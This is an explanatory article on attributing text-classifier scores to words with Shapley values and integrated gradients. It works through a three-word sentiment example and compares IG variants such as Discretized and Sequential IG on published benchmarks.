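# Shapley values and integrated gradients for text classifiers: scoring words and phrases, and where the scores disagree

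## Text classifiers, absent words and the Shapley value

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into classes, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an e-mail. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular sentence received its score. Attribution methods partly explain a text's score by dividing it among the words, giving each word a positive or negative number for its contribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes this task from interpretability, which it defines as how far a person can predict or audit a model from its structure, and from causal analysis, which concerns the effect of an outside intervention on a feature.

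The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. As an attribution method for text, it averages what each word adds to the model's score over many partial versions of the sentence. Integrated gradients, a 2017 attribution method, adds up the gradients (slopes) of the score along a path from an empty reference input to the real sentence. If both methods use the same reference input, their attributions add up to the same total, but the methods can rank the words differently. The Shapley value is easier to work out by hand because it requires only a table of scores and no calculus.

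### From a sentence to a score

A classifier first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. The model looks up an embedding vector for each token, a list of typically several hundred numbers learned during training. The network's layers then combine these vectors, so the model's computation at the position of "worth" depends on the words around it. A final layer reduces the result to one number per class, called the logit, which can be any real number.

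Users mostly see a probability instead. With two classes and a single logit $z$ for "positive", the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives 50%, +5 gives 99.3% and −4 gives 1.8%. With more classes, the model exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their sum. The two-class curve flattens at both ends, so raising the logit from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the probability, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only about one.

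Dividing "the score" therefore requires choosing a scale first. Sarpong and Commey use the logit of the class being explained. In *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, a review for language processing, Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022) illustrate a sentiment explanation with numbers that look like probabilities. In their example, the words of "Sorry! I wish that went better" account for the difference between an average prediction of 0.5 and an output of 0.29. Both scales are legitimate, but they sometimes give different results, as a calculation below shows.

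Some models make the division trivial. If a classifier only adds up a fixed weight for each word it finds, then the weight is the contribution. A network that mixes its vectors has no such weights. The word "not" does one thing to "worth watching" and something close to the opposite to "bad", and nowhere in the network is there a single number for the effect of "not". An attribution method has to construct one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe the construction as a second, much simpler model placed over the first:

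$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_0$ is the score with no words, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of word $i$. The value of $g$ must equal the classifier's score when every word is present, but it need not, and often cannot, match the score when only some words are present.

### Players, coalitions and a table of scores

In game-theoretic terms, the units that receive credit are the players. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, allow anything an explanation can be about to be a player, from characters and tokens to embeddings and single neurons. Here, each word is one token and one player. A coalition is a subset of the players that stays in the text while the others are absent. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's score when only the players in coalition $S$ are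 present. By convention, $v$ is zero for the empty coalition, so if the model's logit on an empty input is not zero, one subtracts it from every value of $v$.

A network expects an input at each position, so the analyst replaces an absent word with a filler, such as a vector of zeros or a special mask token. The choice of filler affects every score computed afterwards.

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "not worth watching" and the analyst has scored all eight coalitions of these three words. The numbers are invented.

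| Words present | Score $v(S)$ (logit) | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
| not | −1 | 0.269 |
| worth | +1 | 0.731 |
| watching | 0 | 0.500 |
| not, worth | −2 | 0.119 |
| not, watching | −1 | 0.269 |
| worth, watching | +5 | 0.993 |
| not, worth, watching | −4 | 0.018 |

The pattern is plausible for English. "Watching" on its own is neutral, "worth" is slightly positive, and "worth watching" is a strong recommendation, which "not" turns into a strong warning. The task is to divide −4 among the three words.

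A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the value it adds by joining, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. For "not", this is −1 when the text is otherwise empty and −9 when "worth watching" is already there. For "worth", it changes sign, from 5 when added to "watching" to −3 when added to "not watching".

Leave-one-out is a shortcut that uses only the last step. It deletes one word from the full sentence and records the drop in the score. This gives −9 for "not", −3 for "worth" and −2 for "watching", which add up to −14, although the score to be divided was −4. When words duplicate each other, the total can instead be too small in magnitude. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that if two inputs play an identical and critical role, and one of them would have been enough, leave-one-out assigns zero to both. For example, if a review contains "dull" and "boring" and a model's score falls to −3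 as soon as either word appears, deleting one word changes nothing, so both get zero. The Shapley value gives each of them −1.5.

### Averaging over all orders

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes his value through a thought experiment. The players line up in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and join one at a time. Each receives whatever the total gains or loses at the moment of joining. The value of a player is the average of that amount over all orders:

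$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

where $n$ is the number of players, $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The order of joining has nothing to do with the order of the words in the sentence. When "watching" joins first and "not" second, the model receives "not", a filler and "watching", each in its usual position.

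Three words can be ordered in six ways. The table follows a layout that *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) uses for a three-player game.

| Order of joining | not | worth | watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, worth, watching | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| not, watching, worth | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| worth, not, watching | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| worth, watching, not | −9 | +1 | +4 |
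| watching, not, worth | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| watching, worth, not | −9 | +5 | 0 |
| Sum | −24 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value (sum ÷ 6) | **−4** | **0** | **0** |

Every row adds up to −4, because each order starts from the empty text and ends at the full sentence. The Shapley value of a word is the average of its column. "Not" lowers the score in all six orders, and its average is the whole −4. "Worth" lowers the score in three orders and raises it in three. Its entries run from −3 to +5, and none of them is close to their average of 0. In the game that Rozemberczki and colleagues use, the average gives a fair idea of the individual entries, because every marginal contribution is positive and between 2 and 14.

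Many orders repeat the same comparison. "Not" joins an empty text in two of the six orders and joins "worth watching" in two others. Collecting the repeats gives the formula in its other usual form, a sum over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

$N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ the number of players in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$: they can line up among themselves in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. With three players the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. For "not" this gives

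$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-9) = -4.$$

The subset form requires a classifier score for every coalition of words. A sentence of $n$ words has $2^n$ coalitions, which is eight for this example and more than a million for twenty words, so in practice analysts score only a sample of them.

The Shapley values also depend on the scale used for the model's output. On the probability column, the same arithmetic divides 0.018 − 0.500 = −0.482 into about −0.543 for "not", +0.051 for "worth" and +0.010 for "watching". "Not" still dominates, but "worth" and "watching" no longer tie at zero, and a reader would conclude that "worth" pulled the verdict a little towards praise. The model hasn't changed, but the probability scale compresses the +5 of "worth watching" far more than the scores near zero, so the positive and negative entries no longer cancel.

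### What the four axioms require

The case for averaging over orders rests on four properties, or axioms. Shapley values are the only division that satisfies all four.

Efficiency, which writers on attribution often call completeness, requires the attributions to add up to $v(N)$, the score of the full text minus the score of the empty one. All of $v(N)$ is therefore divided among the words, and no part is counted twice. Leave-one-out violated this requirement with its −14.

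Under symmetry, two words receive the same attribution if each changes the score by the same amount whenever it joins a coalition that contains neither. Their spelling, position and part of speech affect their attributions only through $v$. Two words in a real sentence will hardly ever meet the condition exactly, since a network responds at least slightly to position, and the axiom is useful mainly in the proof of uniqueness.

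The dummy axiom (also called null player) gives a Shapley value of zero to a word that never changes the classifier's score, whichever other words are present. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe such a token in terms of masking: masking it never changes the prediction, however many other tokens are also masked. A word can also have a Shapley value of zero without being a dummy. In the example, "worth" and "watching" both have a value of zero, but either can change the logit by several points.

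The linearity axiom requires that if an analyst averages the logits of two classifiers, the attributions for the combined classifier must be the averages of the attributions for each. Similarly, a word's attribution for the margin between two classes must be its attribution for one class minus that for the other. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, defend the axiom by arguing that attribution forces a linear description onto the model anyway, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. Linearity does not extend to nonlinear functions such as the one that converts logits to probabilities, which is why the two calculations above could give different results.

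Shapley used only three axioms. According to *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he stated efficiency for any coalition $T$ that carries the game, meaning that players outside $T$ never affect the score. The members of $T$ must then share exactly $v(T)$. This version implies the dummy axiom. If a word never affects the score, the full sentence and the sentence without that word both carry the game. Their totals are equal, so the word's share is zero.

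### Interaction terms and the equal split

The proof that only one division satisfies the axioms uses a second way of writing the score table, which also explains the two zeros.

An interaction term $m(T)$ is the part of the score that appears only when all the players in $T$ are present together. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. For a single word it is simply the word's own score. For a larger set, one takes the score of the set and subtracts the terms of all the smaller sets inside it:

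$$m(T) = v(T) - \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subsetneq T} m(R)$$

The single words give $m(\text{not}) = -1$, $m(\text{worth}) = +1$ and $m(\text{watching}) = 0$. "Not" and "worth" score −2 together and their separate scores add up to 0, so the pair's term is −2. "Not" and "watching" score −1 together, which equals the sum of their separate scores, so their term is 0. "Worth" and "watching" score +5 together and their separate scores add up to +1, so their term is +4. These six terms add up to −1 + 1 + 0 − 2 + 0 + 4 = +2. The full sentence scores −4, so the term for all three words is −6.

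Someone who knew how the model treats each word and each pair, and assumed no further interaction, would predict a mildly positive score of +2 for "not worth watching". The verdict reverses entirely because of the last term, the part of the score that needs all three words.

Adding up the terms of every set inside a coalition gives the coalition's score, so the terms contain the same information as the original table. They also split the game into simpler games, one for each set $T$, in which the players in $T$ earn $m(T)$ if all of them are present and nothing otherwise. Shapley's 1967 paper gives an example, a market in which one trader owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A single glove is worthless, a pair sells for a dollar, and each trader's value is 50 cents.

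For such a piece the axioms leave no freedom, as Sarpong and Commey set out. Players outside $T$ never change the outcome, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts, and efficiency makes those amounts add up to $m(T)$. Each member therefore receives $m(T)/|T|$. Linearity then allows the pieces to be put back together:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

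A word's Shapley value is thus the sum of its own term, half of every pair term that includes it, a third of every such triple term, and so on.

| Interaction term | $m(T)$ | Share of not | Share of worth | Share of watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −1 | | |
| worth | +1 | | +1 | |
| not, worth | −2 | −1 | −1 | |
| worth, watching | +4 | | +2 | +2 |
| not, worth, watching | −6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
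| Total | −4 | **−4** | **0** | **0** |

"Watching" receives +2 for its half of the recommendation and −2 for its third of the reversal. "Worth" receives +1, +2, −1 and −2. Both words get an attribution of 0 because their contributions cancel. A true dummy, such as a stray comma to which the model never responds, would have no contributions to cancel, but its published attribution would also be 0. The attributions therefore lose information. With values of −4, 0 and 0, the simple model $g$ gives "worth watching" a score of 0, while the classifier gives it +5.

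The −6 vanishes when any one of the three words is absent, so the table of scores gives no reason to treat them differently. This is a sound defence of the axiom that splits the −6 equally. A grammarian might still want to assign all of it to "not", which does the negating, and leave the praise in "worth watching" intact, but that would need a reason from outside $v$. The third assigned to "watching" is therefore a convention for sharing joint effects, not a measurement of something the model does with "watching" in particular. Mosca and colleagues consider single-word scores an oversimplification for text because words interact so strongly, and they recommend scoring phrases and whole sentences as well.

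The argument by interaction terms works for any table whose empty coalition has a score of zero, which makes it suitable for text. Shapley's original theorem dealt with games in which two groups together always achieve at least the sum of what they achieve separately. This is a natural assumption for traders, who can decline to cooperate, but it can fail for words. "Not" scores −1 and "worth watching" scores +5, but together they score −4, which is below their sum of +4. Later proofs of the theorem removed the restriction.

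### From game theory to SHAP

Economists and game theorists had used the value for decades before anyone applied it to predictions. Shapley's 1967 examples include a landlord and the peasants who work his cornfield. In 2001, Lipovetsky and Conklin used the idea in statistics to assign importance to the variables of a linear regression when those variables overlap in what they measure. Their method required training a new model for every subset of variables. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later applied the idea to individual predictions. They filled in missing variables from the training data instead of retraining, and used sampling to avoid going through every subset. Datta, Sen and Zick arrived at a nearly identical sampling scheme in 2016 as part of a framework called Quantitative Input Influence.

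Lundberg and Lee combined these ideas in 2017 under the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They observed that six existing methods produce an explanation of the additive form $g$. Three of them already used Shapley's formula. The others were LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of the input, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the network. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only method of this form that has local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for efficiency. Missingness gives zero to features that are absent from the original input. Consistency compares two models: if a word's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in the first model as in the second, its attribution must be at least as large too. The theorem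 builds on Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, which replaced both linearity and the dummy axiom with a monotonicity condition of this kind. This condition is easier to justify for text explanations, since few users have a view on what should happen when two games are added together, but most would be puzzled if a word came to matter more in every context and its attribution fell.

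The same paper connects Shapley values with regression. They are the coefficients of the additive model that best fits the score table, provided that the fit is exact for the empty and full texts and that each other coalition has a particular weight. With three words, the other six coalitions have equal weights, and ordinary least squares under the same two exact-fit conditions again gives −4, 0 and 0 for "not worth watching". No additive model that meets these conditions fits the table better overall, so the poor prediction for "worth watching" is not an error in the method.

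Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide a score the way the Shapley value does. Participants recruited online learned of a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. They then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley value gives 1 to each, and people's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This supports the claim that the division feels fair to people who already understand a simple rule. It is less relevant to a network that nobody understands, where people have to rely on the explanation instead.

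The method spread quickly. Mosca and colleagues counted about 6,900 papers citing Lundberg and Lee by May 2022, roughly 3,200 of them from 2021, and reviewed 41 methods based on SHAP or on Shapley values more broadly. Language processing was slower to adopt it. In 2021, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky still found that the prevailing explanations in the field were leave-one-out and attention weights (the numbers a network uses to mix its token vectors).

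Sundararajan and Najmi raise the most serious objection to the uniqueness argument. The theorem singles out one division for a given value function but does not supply that function. Lundberg and Lee define the score of a coalition as the model's expected output given the features that are present, so the score depends on the data as well as the model. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a case in which two features tend to occur together but the model uses only one. The expected output changes when either feature becomes known, and the unused feature receives half of the total. The dummy axiom still holds for $v$, but it no longer guarantees that a feature the model ignores receives zero. If $v$ instead comes from running the model with a fixed filler in the empty positions, as in the table for "not worth watching", a word that the model ignores does receive zero.

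Shapley's 1967 paper also has a formula for games with a continuous mass of players, each too small to matter alone, instead of a few individuals. In this formula, the sum over orders becomes an integral of partial derivatives along a straight line from none of the players to all of them. Shapley had worked it out with Robert Aumann for problems in economics. Replacing the production function with a classifier gives the formula for integrated gradients.

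## Integrated gradients for words

The gradient of a classifier's score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when only that number increases slightly. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, the slopes are the weights, so multiplying each input by its slope gives its contribution to the score. The same multiplication can be applied to a network, but it fails where the score has levelled off, because the slopes there are close to zero even for inputs that raised the score.

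Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the failure with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. So $f$ rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the score rises from 0 to 1. Only $x$ can have caused the change, but the slope at $x=2$ is zero, so $x$ receives zero attribution. This violates a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution.

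Text classifiers saturate in the same way. When a review is emphatic enough to score 99.3%, the probability curve is nearly flat, so every word has a tiny gradient, even the words that raised the score. Using logits instead of probabilities removes this plateau, but not the plateaus inside the network.

IG averages the slope along the whole path from the baseline to the input instead of taking it only at the input. For $f$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score.

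DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also handle plateaus, because they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients. But the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so these methods, unlike IG, can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

### One score per token

For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a score $F$, the attribution of the $i$-th number in the input is

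$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, it traces a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line.

For a text, $x$ consists of the embedding vectors of all tokens laid end to end. With three tokens and 768 numbers per vector, a common size, IG produces 2,304 attributions, and a single component of an embedding means nothing to a reader. The usual remedy, which Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, spell out, is to add up the attributions of all components $j$ that belong to token $k$:

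$$A_k = \sum_j \mathrm{IG}_{kj}(x)$$

The scores for the pieces of a word can be added in the same way to score the whole word. The tokenizer of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, splits "unmotivated" into three pieces. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) add the three scores to get one for the word.

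These sums are meaningful because IG satisfies completeness. The proof takes two lines. Write $h(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the score at point $\alpha$ of the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $h(1) - h(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of all the attributions on the right. The score must be continuous and have a slope almost everywhere, as it does for networks built from ReLU, sigmoid and pooling units. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points (20 to 300 were usually enough in 2017), and the gap between the attributions' total and $F(x) - F(x')$ shows how good the approximation is.

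### Three dials turned up together

The embedding vectors can be hidden behind one number per word. Let $b_k$ be the baseline vector for position $k$ and $e_k$ the word's own vector, and give the position a dial $t_k$ that sets its vector to $b_k + t_k(e_k - b_k)$. At 0 the position holds the filler, at 1 it holds the word, and at 0.5 it holds the point halfway between them. Write $g(t_1, \dots, t_n)$ for the model's score at these settings, minus its score with all dials at 0. By the chain rule again, the slope of $g$ with respect to dial $k$ is the sum of the component slopes, each multiplied by its distance $e_{kj} - b_{kj}$. The token's score becomes

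$$A_k = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial t_k}(t, t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

Integrated gradients (IG) moves all the words from their baseline embeddings to their actual embeddings at the same rate, and credits each word with the score changes that come through its own embedding. This also justifies adding a word's components with their signs, since at each point on the path their sum is the rate at which the score changes as the whole word moves toward its actual embedding.

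When every dial is at 0 or 1, $g$ gives the score of a coalition, as in the table for "not worth watching". That table contains nothing about intermediate settings. Suppose the network behaves like this, with $t_1$ for "not", $t_2$ for "worth" and $t_3$ for "watching":

$$g = -t_1 + t_2 - 2\,t_1 t_2 + 4\,t_2 t_3 - 6\,t_1 t_2^2\, t_3$$

The coefficients are the interaction terms from before, so $g$ matches all eight scores. For example, $g$ is 1 + 4 = 5 when "worth" and "watching" are at 1 and "not" is at 0, and −4 when all three are at 1. The square on $t_2$ doesn't change these scores, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. It changes $g$ only at values between 0 and 1, where IG computes gradients.

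The three slopes are

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial t_1} = -1 - 2t_2 - 6t_2^2 t_3, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial t_2} = 1 - 2t_1 + 4t_3 - 12\,t_1 t_2 t_3, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial t_3} = 4t_2 - 6t_1 t_2^2$$

When every dial is set to $t$, the partial derivatives are $-1 - 2t - 6t^3$ for "not", $1 + 2t - 12t^3$ for "worth" and $4t - 6t^3$ for "watching".

| Setting $t$ of all dials | Slope for not | Slope for worth | Slope for watching | Score |
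|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −1.59 | +1.31 | +0.91 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | −2.75 | +0.50 | +1.25 | +0.13 |
| 0.75 | −5.03 | −2.56 | +0.47 | −0.77 |
| 1 | −9 | −9 | −2 | −4 |
| Average over the path (IG) | **−3.5** | **−1** | **+0.5** | |

The averages in the last row come from the integrals: −1 − 1 − 1.5 for "not", 1 + 1 − 3 for "worth" and 2 − 1.5 for "watching". They add up to −4, as completeness requires. The gradient at the finished sentence, in the row for $t = 1$, is −9 for both "not" and "worth" and adds up to −20, five times the correct total. The plain gradient fails here in the opposite way to the ReLU example, because the score is steepest at the end of the path.

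"Watching" has a positive attribution even though its slope at the full sentence is negative. Over most of the path, the recommendation in "worth watching" outweighs the reversal by "not", and the score stays slightly above zero until 58% of the way along. IG gives that stretch the same weight as the rest of the path. The Shapley values for the same table were −4, 0 and 0.

### Questions and translations

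Sundararajan and colleagues tried IG on two text models in 2017. One was a small convolutional network trained on the WikiTableQuestions dataset to classify questions by the type of answer they need: a number, a date, a text string, or yes or no. Systems with hand-written rules do this by looking for trigger phrases, so a working attribution method should identify the same phrases, and perhaps new ones.

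With an all-zero baseline, the words with high attributions were mostly ones that rule-writers already used, such as "how many" for a numeric answer. IG also identified "total number" as a trigger for numeric answers, which could become a new rule. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ?", IG attributed the yes/no prediction to "charles". A first name doesn't determine whether a question has a yes/no answer, so the network had probably learned a chance pattern in its training data.

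The paper shows attributions for nine questions but does not measure how often attributions are right. Their agreement with known rules makes the method plausible, but a network could reach the right class in another way while the attributions happened to fall on sensible words. The attribution to "Charles" is more informative because nobody would have guessed it. The paper does not report replacing "Charles" with other names to see whether the score changes, which would be a direct check.

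The other text model was a large translation system, for which integrated gradients divides the probability of each output token among the input tokens. For "good morning ladies and gentlemen", "morning" got most of the credit for the German "Morgen", and "and" got most of the credit for "und". This network was so nonlinear that the integral took 100 to 1,000 steps.

### Between two word vectors

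The point halfway between the vectors of a filler and "worth" usually corresponds to no word, whereas a photograph at half brightness is still a photograph. The network received only vectors from its vocabulary during training, which did not constrain its gradients elsewhere. Sanyal and Ren therefore argue that many of the gradients IG collects are weak evidence of how the model handles language.

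Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives attributions that add up to the right total, by the same proof as for the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues call this family path methods. They choose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the function. Methods that use a different path lose this guarantee in exchange for measuring the gradient at better points.

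Discretized IG, Sanyal and Ren's proposal, makes the exchange by routing each word through the neighbourhood of other words. The algorithm starts at the real word's vector and works back to the baseline:

- It looks up the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and picks one as an anchor. The "greedy" variant takes the neighbour that needs the least alteration in the next step. The "max-count" variant takes the one with the most components already lying between word and baseline.
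- It keeps those components of the anchor and resets the others to values just inside the permitted range. The result is the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor.

The method multiplies the gradient at each point by the step to the next point and adds up the products. Sanyal and Ren require that no component reverse direction along the path, so that the sum approximates the integral.

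Sanyal and Ren tested the method on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, each trained to classify film reviews from three datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes). One measure was comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the 20% of words that a method ranks highest. With DistilBERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness was 0.310 for the greedy variant and 0.248 for plain IG, and the average distance from the path to the nearest real word was a third smaller for the greedy variant. They report that the method beat plain IG in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, though for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes the better variant's comprehensiveness was 0.148, against 0.149 for plain IG.

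Their own follow-up tests leave the explanation open. When they picked anchors at random from the entire vocabulary, most of the improvement on IMDB remained, so the search among neighbours contributes little. The correlation between how close a path stayed to real words and how good the result was also varied widely, from 1.00 for DistilBERT on SST-2 to −0.68 for RoBERTa on IMDB. Human annotators preferred the new highlights to those of plain IG on 100 short sentences, but they were judging which highlights best justified the model's prediction, which doesn't show whether the highlights reflect how the model reached it.

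Snapping to words also makes the steps uneven and sometimes long, so the sum of the scores can be far from the total it should match. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured median errors between 30% and 110% for Discretized IG. Their variant first marks evenly spaced points on the straight line, then looks for a word near each one. This reduced the errors to between 15% and 31%, which is still large for a method valued because its scores are supposed to add up. In sentiment classification, the variant nearly always beat plain and Discretized IG, with a comprehensiveness of 0.389 for DistilBERT on SST-2.

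That comparison changes two things at once. Uniform Discretized IG starts from the [MASK] token, while the figures for plain IG on SST-2 are identical to Sanyal and Ren's, which used the padding token as the filler. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, had already run plain and Discretized IG with both fillers, alongside a method of his own. On SST-2, comprehensiveness came out as follows:

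| Method | Filler | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IG | padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Discretized IG | padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Sequential IG | padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Plain IG | [MASK] | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized IG | [MASK] | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential IG | [MASK] | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

Discretized IG, which routes the path through real words, improves on plain IG when the path starts from the padding token. When it starts from [MASK], plain IG beats Discretized IG on comprehensiveness for every model and all three datasets. Plain IG with [MASK] also reaches 0.445 for DistilBERT, above the 0.389 of Uniform Discretized IG, although the figures come from separate papers and are only roughly comparable. The intermediate points on a straight path are indeed not words, but this seems a weak explanation for poor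 attributions, because changing the starting point improves them more than routing the path through real words does.

### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard objects to what happens to the whole sentence rather than to any single word vector. Plain IG interpolates all the words at once, so the model's intermediate inputs are sentences made entirely of interpolated words, whose meaning may have nothing to do with the original. In the example, the model scores "not worth watching" as slightly positive at half strength.

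Sequential IG keeps the rest of the sentence intact. For each token $k$ it takes as its baseline the real sentence $\bar{x}^k$ with only that token replaced by [MASK], and integrates from there to the full sentence:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{kj}(x) = (x_{kj} - \bar{x}^k_{kj}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^k + \alpha (x - \bar{x}^k)\big)}{\partial x_{kj}}\, d\alpha$$

It then adds up each token's components and divides all token scores in the text by a common factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. With [MASK] as the filler, it had higher comprehensiveness than plain IG in seven of Enguehard's nine combinations.

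The token scores turn out to be something familiar. Between $\bar{x}^k$ and $x$ only the components of token $k$ change, so the completeness proof applies to that token alone:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{kj}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^k)$$

Before division by the common factor, a token's total is its leave-one-out score, which is the score of the full sentence minus the score with only that token masked. Enguehard states this equation as a form of completeness for each word. It also means that any path between the same two endpoints gives the same token total. The gradients affect only how that total is divided among the embedding components, which people don't usually examine.

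With the other two words fixed at 1, the slope for "not" is −9 throughout, the slope for "worth" is $3 - 12t_2$, which averages −3, and the slope for "watching" is −2. These are the leave-one-out scores from the previous section, so Sequential IG has the same weaknesses. Its scores add up to the wrong total, and words that duplicate each other get zero.

Integrating gradients separately for each token is a slow way to compute how much the classifier's output changes when that token is masked. For a sentence of 25 tokens, ten integration steps per token require 250 gradient calculations and yield an approximation. Running the classifier 26 times, once on the full sentence and once with each token masked, gives the exact changes without any gradients.

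The equation also shows that Sequential IG gives equal credit to two identical words in a model that treats both positions alike, contrary to a claim in Enguehard's appendix. If $F(a, b) = F(b, a)$ and both words are $a$, the two scores are $F(a,a) - F(\text{[MASK]}, a)$ and $F(a,a) - F(a, \text{[MASK]})$, which are equal.

In an independent test, Aghababaei and colleagues found less benefit from Sequential IG than Enguehard did. They used a RoBERTa model that rates agency (how strongly a text expresses goals and the pursuit of them) on four collections of tweets, film reviews and personal stories. Sequential IG took ten times as long to run as plain IG and improved on it only in comprehensiveness, on texts of up to about ten tokens. This exception fits the equation, because removing the top 20% of a ten-token text means removing two tokens, and a ranking by the effect of single removals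 is almost certain to do well on such a test. Their plain IG used zero vectors instead of the padding token, which may be why it was harder to beat.

### Paths proposed since 2025

Several recent proposals for better paths come from outside text research. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a singular value decomposition to add the structurally important components of the input first. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) works with genetic data, which are as discrete as words, and builds the path from genotypes that occur in real people.

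*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) keeps the straight-line path but uses a language model trained to fill in masked tokens at every position. Through this training, [MASK] comes to mean "no information here", and the paper argues that the line from [MASK] to a word therefore passes through states similar to those in training. This is true only of the two ends, because masking in training replaces whole tokens. A vector 30% of the way from [MASK] to "worth" is as unlike this model's training inputs as it is unlike any other model's.

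*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) also stays on the straight line, but averages IG over many baselines placed along it. The paper proves that this equals a single integral in which gradients closer to the real input count for more. With baselines spread evenly, the weight at setting $t$ is $t$, and the words in "not worth watching" receive about −2.37, −1.23 and +0.13. These add up to −3.47, and the missing −0.53 is the average score along the path. The method therefore gives less weight to the unfamiliar region near the baseline, but loses exact completeness.

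Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, choose a path that avoids steep regions as far as possible, to prevent large positive and negative attributions that cancel in the total. They propose an axiom that the absolute values of the attributions should add up to the absolute change in the score. Plain IG violates this axiom in the example, since 3.5 + 1 + 0.5 is 5 and the score changed by 4. The new path did better in their tests on synthetic points and photographs.

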